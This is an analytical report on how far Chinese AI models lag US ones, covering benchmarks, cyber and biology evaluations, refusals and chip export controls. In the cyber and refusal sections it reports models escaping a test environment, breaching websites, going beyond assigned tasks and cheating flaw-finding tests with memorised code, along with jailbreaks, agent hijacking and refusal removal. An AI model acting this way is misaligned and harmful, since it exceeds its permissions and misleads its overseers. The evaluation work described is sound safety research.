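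DeepSeek reported a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI has an obvious interest in finding a larger gap. When its first DeepSeek evaluation came out in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench to check whether it is fair.

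CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that its setup worked. Committing in advance rules out picking benchmarks by their results, but the set can still favour one side. CAISI weights domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. Applied to the nine benchmarks above, this puts half the total weight on the cyber test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the three where V4 did worst. V4's cyber score is also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the IRT model to fill in the rest. The eight-month figure draws on a wider set of 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the weights there may differ.

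The best reason to trust CAISI's result is that Epoch, using different tests and a different formula, also found V4 comparable to GPT-5. V4 scores 149.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), just under GPT-5's 150.

CAISI and Epoch could still disagree about the number of months. V4 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. Epoch's rule for countries would start counting later, when the frontier moved more than a point beyond V4. GPT-5 Pro barely passed that threshold in October 2025, which gives a lag of six and a half months. V4 was also probably not the best Chinese model of its month. Epoch gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, a score of 151.0, although the margins of error overlap. So some of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's recent figures comes from when each starts counting and which model it counts.

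CAISI's older evaluations show a similar pattern. In September 2025, the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that autumn, it scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and slightly higher on one of the mathematics contests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which requires multi-step software repairs, it solved 56% of tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4 solved 67%.

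### Why "2.7%" is compatible with months

Many articles covered Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), including Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) in April. The figure that got the most attention was a 2.7% gap between the best US and Chinese models on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. The Next Web (2026) reported ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

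That percentage has no useful meaning. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between Arena ratings matter, and a rating of zero does not mean zero ability. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the percentage gap would become 8.4%.

By the usual Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), the 39-point lead means that people comparing answers from the two models should prefer Claude's about 56% of the time. In the same month, the best Chinese model on the ECI was about seven months behind, by Epoch's scores and its rule for countries. Both results can be right because most chat questions don't need the newest model. If both models answer a question well, the vote depends on tone, length and layout, and won't show a difference in their ability to write a large program.

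Chinese models have almost caught up with US models at the kind of conversation people have on Arena. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A lead that large means winning at least 85% of comparisons.

Other percentages need similar care. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at "around 3 percent" by October. Test scores have a true zero, but they also have a maximum, so once the leader is near 100%, a follower can close the gap without getting any closer in ability. In CAISI's table, V4 averages 96% on the three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 averages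 98%, so those scores alone would put V4 two percent behind.

### What each set of tests rewards

How close a Chinese model appears also depends heavily on the kind of work tested. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, though all three US models were less than two months old. Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which the model takes a series of actions by itself. None covered very long documents, cyber, biology or advanced mathematics.

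In outside tests, K3's lag ranged from nothing to more than seven months, depending on the task. It led every other model at building web pages on WebDev Arena and matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A single overall figure doesn't show this range, which matters to anyone worried about one particular ability.

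Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is weighted towards tasks that K3 did well on. Agentic tasks and fairly short programming tasks made up 58% of it in July, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its matched lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months, and the Chinese and American trend lines were 2.9 months apart. If both trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on this index in late 2027.

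By the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the same index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. US companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Without scores for the old and new models on the same version of the index, it isn't possible to say how much of the 18-point gap is new. Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months if chip shortages and US measures against distillation slow Chinese companies down.

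### Is the gap growing?

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, US and Chinese models | 7 months on average, 2023 to 2025 | About 6 months on average, January to September 2026; 6 to 7 months in December | Roughly steady | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk |
| ECI, closed and open-weight models | 3 months, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider | Epoch AI |
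| CAISI's benchmarks | Also about 8 months, from its trend lines | 8 months, April 2026 | Roughly steady | CAISI |
| Arena ratings | More than 300 points, May 2023 | 39 points, March 2026 | Closing | Fortune |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage | 9%, May 2026 | 6%, June 2026 | Closing | ChinaTechNews |
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months, July 2026 | 18 points, November 2026 | Wider, but the tests changed | scaling01; Tom's Hardware |

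The ECI and CAISI's benchmarks are better guides to the frontier than Arena or a simple percentage because they account for each test's difficulty. Both show a roughly steady lag. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have kept showing Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep hearing that China is catching up. Most of the measures that show China catching up either have a ceiling or reward skills many models already have.

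A steady lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability. Before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag equalled 3.5 points. The frontier now rises by 14 points a year, and the same lag equals about 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Chinese developers have had to more than double their pace to stay seven months behind. Governments can use the lag in months to estimate how long they have to prepare before an ability becomes freely available, but the gap in points is a better measure of who has the advantage at a given time.

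### Cost, long tasks and unreleased models

These scores don't account for the cost of doing the work. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site. The work cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35, so Chinese models aren't always cheaper than US ones.

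CAISI found something similar when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025 CAISI had found that a US model matched DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. DeepSeek therefore seems to have become more competitive on cost, though the two comparisons used different benchmarks and models. For many companies, cost matters more than a few months of lag. The founder of Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, told Businessweek that switching most of its work to a MiniMax model cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. He would use Anthropic's models if cost were not a problem.

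Reliability on long tasks is harder to judge because most benchmarks consist of fairly short problems. Small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for a model at 98%. Real models can correct some of their errors, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, V4's weak results on PortBench suggest that Chinese models may be further behind on long tasks than their overall scores imply. CAISI caps how much text a model can process per task, so even PortBench provides little evidence about jobs that take days.

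Every published lag is probably too short, because it leaves out the time models are used internally before release. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but US companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the US lead, a personal estimate that would bring it to eight to nine months. The case of Mythos Preview is roughly consistent with that adjustment. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, although scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the version launched in April. The first publicly released model at about that level on the ECI was GPT-5.5 Pro, released two months later on 23 April. One case can't establish an average, and the true figure could be larger, because companies don't have to disclose which models they use internally.

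## How capable and how well guarded are these models in cyberattack and biology?

Governments worry most about two of the abilities that an overall score combines: attacking computer systems and helping to make biological weapons. Government institutes and security companies tested several Chinese models on cyberattack in 2026, but there is much less evidence on biology.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber, which are lags of about six and four months. The scores below are percentages.

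| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| PortBench (software) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 75 | 83 | 80 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics, average of three contests | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |

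GLM-5.2 nearly matches the US models in mathematics and science. On PortBench and the two cyber tests, it gets at most slightly more than half the best score. A lag of only four months can correspond to a gap that large because US models improved very quickly at cyber tasks in the spring. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April.

### Attacks on a web browser

CTF-Archive consists of 285 security puzzles. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses, and reports the share the model achieved. A model can therefore score fairly well without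 completing any attack. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws, because it supplies them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave K3 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24%. CAISI alone had given GLM-5.2 21% two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between the two assessments mean little. K3 didn't manage to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that those models averaged 76% overall, and suggests that K3's weakness may come from training on Claude's outputs, since Anthropic's service blocks advanced cyber requests.

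The institutes also estimated K3's overall cyber capability, but only from ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. K3's estimate is less certain than those for other models, which had results from more kinds of task. It could be too high or too low if K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

The institutes tested the US models with the service safeguards switched off, as CAISI had done for its GLM-5.2 comparison. This is the right way to compare ability, but it overstates how much more help the public could get from a US model than from K3. The public uses the US models with safeguards on, while anyone who downloads K3 gets all the ability the institutes measured.

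### An attack on a simulated company

Breaking into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out the rest by itself. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens.

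K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. One of K3's attempts completed the whole attack, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

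One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert someone. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and always contains a route to the end, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

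### How UK AISI measures the cyber lag

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. As with the matched lags above, the institute looked for earlier closed models with about the same results and counted the months between release dates.

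The first set of tests had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen were suitable for someone technical with little security experience, such as a data analyst, and eight were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

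GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones, where it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulated networks. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

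UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big improvements of April 2026. It tested only cyber abilities and says no conclusions can be drawn about other fields. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

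Lower prices narrow the practical gap further. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition won't help with a step the model cannot do.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

Within five months of Mythos Preview's launch, an open-weight model came close to it on one benchmark. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability had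 developed faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation tests had more than doubled.

Anthropic then ran its own tests, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and other software.

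Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how close a rival's model came to its own, although it competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to fear open-weight models. Its findings also have some official support. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 had implied the same lag in June. If both estimates are right, Z.ai kept pace with a very fast-moving US frontier over the summer.

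The security company Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. It tested models on single technical problems, attacks with many dependent stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the multi-stage set, CyScenarioBench. US models began solving parts of it in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a CyScenarioBench scenario. K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of its progress better than GLM-5.2, which had completed no scenarios, but it confirmed no attack in the open-ended searches.

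By late October, GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that, in separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Gemini 4 Argon all 12. The sets of scenarios weren't identical, but Irregular's choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that reviewers examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open and closed models on tests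 of this kind. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

The Israeli company A Security avoided the problem by generating new web applications and planting 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. V4.1-Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures come from one company's own system of agents, with three runs per model, and the costs exclude part of a full scan. V4.1-Flash also went outside its assigned task more often than any other model. Still, the result fits the other evidence if Chinese models are close to US ones at finding ordinary flaws in web applications and further behind on long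 or difficult attacks.

The newest Chinese models may not continue this progress. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The measured cyber lag of open-weight models could therefore grow even if the companies' ability to build models with strong cyber capabilities does not fall behind.

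### What the models refuse

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 thirty questions about cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 turns. These tasks involved building attacks but stated no criminal purpose. Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so a model that decides whether to refuse based on a request's wording will often help attackers.

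Other testers found even fewer refusals. K3's safeguards blocked none of the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI asked it to attempt, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Realtid reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests but complied with 64% of those whose purpose was disguised.

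All of these results concern the Chinese models with their built-in refusals intact. They are a lower limit on how much help the models will give, because a user with the weights can remove the refusals. According to Kumari, Anthropic made a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed and found that it kept most of its normal abilities.

Refusals can also obstruct defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with US models, ran into their guardrails and used GLM-5.2 instead. According to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Stricter refusals would have made these models less useful to both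 companies, though safer in criminals' hands.

Models are also vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides commands in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US ones. Its users are therefore fairly well protected from hijacking, though the model does little to stop them from using it to harm others.

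Models may also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment but, unlike some US models that summer, did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### Biology

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered a larger share of them than the US models, and in more detail, but a smaller share than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI recorded no refusals on its own tasks, which covered areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

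CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident and wrong answer counts as full compliance. It also did not test whether anyone could do more in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 is less guarded than US models, but not how much harm it could help someone do.

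Evidence about the models' knowledge of biology is mostly indirect. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and came within about nine points of Mythos Preview on FrontierScience. Both tests use short-answer or multiple-choice questions, and neither measures practical skill. SaferAI tested biology more directly and placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

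UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to late 2025, found that the best of them outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall capability about equal to that of a US model from December 2025, so it plausibly has some of the same abilities. This is a guess, because overall scores can hide large differences between fields, as K3's browser attacks showed. In November Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, predicted that models would soon be able to do real harm in biology as well as in cyberattack.

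### Misuse so far

Attackers have used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, in real operations. The largest documented case began on 17 October 2026, when a Chinese-linked espionage group called Vapor Panda started using ARTEX, a program that gives language models hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. In 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and US defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

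The security company CrowdStrike, which investigated the campaign, confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. The true total is probably higher. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains. A CrowdStrike executive said the system could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and so may benefit from overstating them, but the group's speed and number of targets are hard to explain without automation.

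The campaign provides only limited evidence about open weights. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at important points. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. And the group may have bought access to DeepSeek's service instead of running the weights itself, in which case DeepSeek could have blocked it.

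The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says DeepSeek's models appeal to hackers in China because they are fairly powerful, cheap to run and easy to customise, and refuse few requests, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 found that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, though it couldn't always identify the model. Some hackers also used the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude Code, but TeamT5 says getting past those models' safeguards takes much more effort.

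TeamT5 had recorded no attack that used the more capable Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. Attackers evidently don't wait for the best available model, so the lag behind the frontier is only a rough guide to when misuse will begin. Cost may not hold them back for long. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Z.ai has published the model's weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

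## How much of the lag comes from restricted access to chips?

The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips that run the world's best AI models, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese developers would probably be closer to the frontier without those restrictions, but it is hard to say how much closer. A Chinese company may also be short of chips because the Chinese government blocks the sale or because the company has less money than its US rivals, and it could still be behind even if it had all the chips it wanted.

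### How a blocked sale weakens a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export controls on chips. According to BIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A developer with fewer chips can compute less in a given time, so it has to train a smaller model, train on less text or wait longer.

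A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips working on one model for weeks or months. Before it starts, researchers test their ideas in many smaller runs. A company short of chips can test fewer ideas, so its algorithms improve more slowly. It also needs chips to answer customers' requests, and if it has too few, it loses sales and has less money for the next model.

Chips that run models for customers need fast memory above all. For each token, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights, which take up 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. The processor has to get these weights from memory before it can use them. Memory that delivers 6,500 gigabytes a second could supply them 125 times a second. Each delivery can serve many customers' requests at once, but slow memory still leaves the processor waiting. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory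 chips placed next to the processor. Post-training also needs HBM, because the model generates huge numbers of attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as answering customers.

Export controls on chips take time to have an effect. Chips last for years, so a company can keep training on the ones it bought before a ban. Suppose two countries start with equal compute, but one can't buy any more chips while the other's compute grows fivefold a year. The first country has a fifth as much compute as the second after a year, and a tenth as much after 17 months. The second country then needs several more months to turn its extra compute into a released model. Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect, because they mostly affect factories that China hasn't built yet.

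### From a shortage to months

A simple calculation gives an idea of how long a delay a shortage could cause. Suppose the compute used for the best US models grows by a factor *g* each year, and Chinese developers always have 1/*k* as much. They reach today's US level after *T* years, once growth has made up the factor *k*:

gᵀ = k, so T = ln k / ln g.

If compute grows fivefold a year and the shortage is tenfold, *T* is ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

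Algorithms also improve, which lets the same chips do more useful work. If they get three times as efficient each year, effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) grows 15-fold a year. If Chinese developers can use every improvement as soon as US developers can, they still have a tenth as much compute, but their effective compute grows tenfold sooner. The delay falls to ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about 10 months.

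In reality, some algorithmic improvements stay secret for a time. If Chinese developers get each improvement *d* years late, their models are delayed by (ln 10 + *d* ln 3) / ln 15 years, or about 13 months when *d* is six months. If they are as late with algorithms as with models, the model delay is 17 months again.

| Shortage of compute | Delay if Chinese developers are equally late with algorithms | Delay if both sides share algorithms at once |
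|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 20 times | 22 months | 13 months |

If algorithms are shared, each halving of the chip shortage cuts the delay by about three months, whatever the shortage's initial size. This result depends heavily on the assumed growth rates, which are round numbers. If US compute only doubled each year, a tenfold shortage would mean a delay of 15 months instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, so it ignores gains from better data and from training on other models' outputs.

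If Chinese and US developers used the same algorithms, a four- to fivefold chip shortage would produce the measured lag of six to seven months. Adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased US models raises the implied shortage to between sixfold and eightfold. If the actual shortage were tenfold or more, Chinese developers would therefore be making up some of the difference in other ways.

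Nobody outside the companies knows how large the compute shortage is. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but US companies rarely disclose their figures. If the best US model took 10²⁶ operations, the shortage would be fivefold, which would account for the whole lag that Epoch AI and others measure. If it took 5 × 10²⁶, the shortage would be 25-fold and the expected lag 14 months, twice the measured lag.

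The history of the lag doesn't show how much of it comes from restricted access to chips either. Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after them. If the shortage had doubled every year since then, the lag should have grown by about three months a year, but it has stayed roughly steady. However, frontier progress has sped up since 2024, and a constant shortage should produce a shorter lag when progress is faster. The shortage could therefore have grown even though the lag stayed steady.

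Access to chips isn't enough to produce leading open models. European developers face no comparable restrictions, yet their best open models rank below the Chinese ones in both rankings that Lambert and Brand use. Money, skilled staff and domestic demand presumably matter too, and Chinese companies would still have less money than the largest US ones if the controls ended tomorrow.

### The H200 chips that China didn't take

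The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In January 2026, it opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip, to China.

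The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, a seller seeking a licence must show that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to US customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chip. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, and BIS still normally refuses permission to re-export them from other countries. The chips therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

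Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Beijing also required import licences, and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company still had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

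Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

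The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion that quarter. If the ten approved buyers had each received 10,000 chips, the average price would have been $24,000, which is plausible. If Nvidia had also sold the 600,000 that quarter, the average would have been only about $3,400. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

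Even 10,000 H200s, running at 40% of their top speed, could repeat the largest Chinese training run so far in about two months. A run 50 times as large would take them about eight years, while 600,000 chips could do it in seven weeks, if anyone could connect them into one system. Chinese companies therefore seem to have enough chips to train models like their current ones, but not enough to do much larger runs, or to do large runs while also running many experiments and serving many customers.

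Beijing limited China's supply of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than the United States did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who says China had largely refused the deliveries before Nvidia stopped them. Chinese policy therefore caused some of the present shortage, although Beijing might not have adopted that policy if it had trusted the United States to keep supplying chips.

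### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had long advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. A new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", largely closes this route. Commerce said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

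Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

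Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer, because Commerce sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved organisations. The limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to data centres that exempt US companies supply or run abroad.

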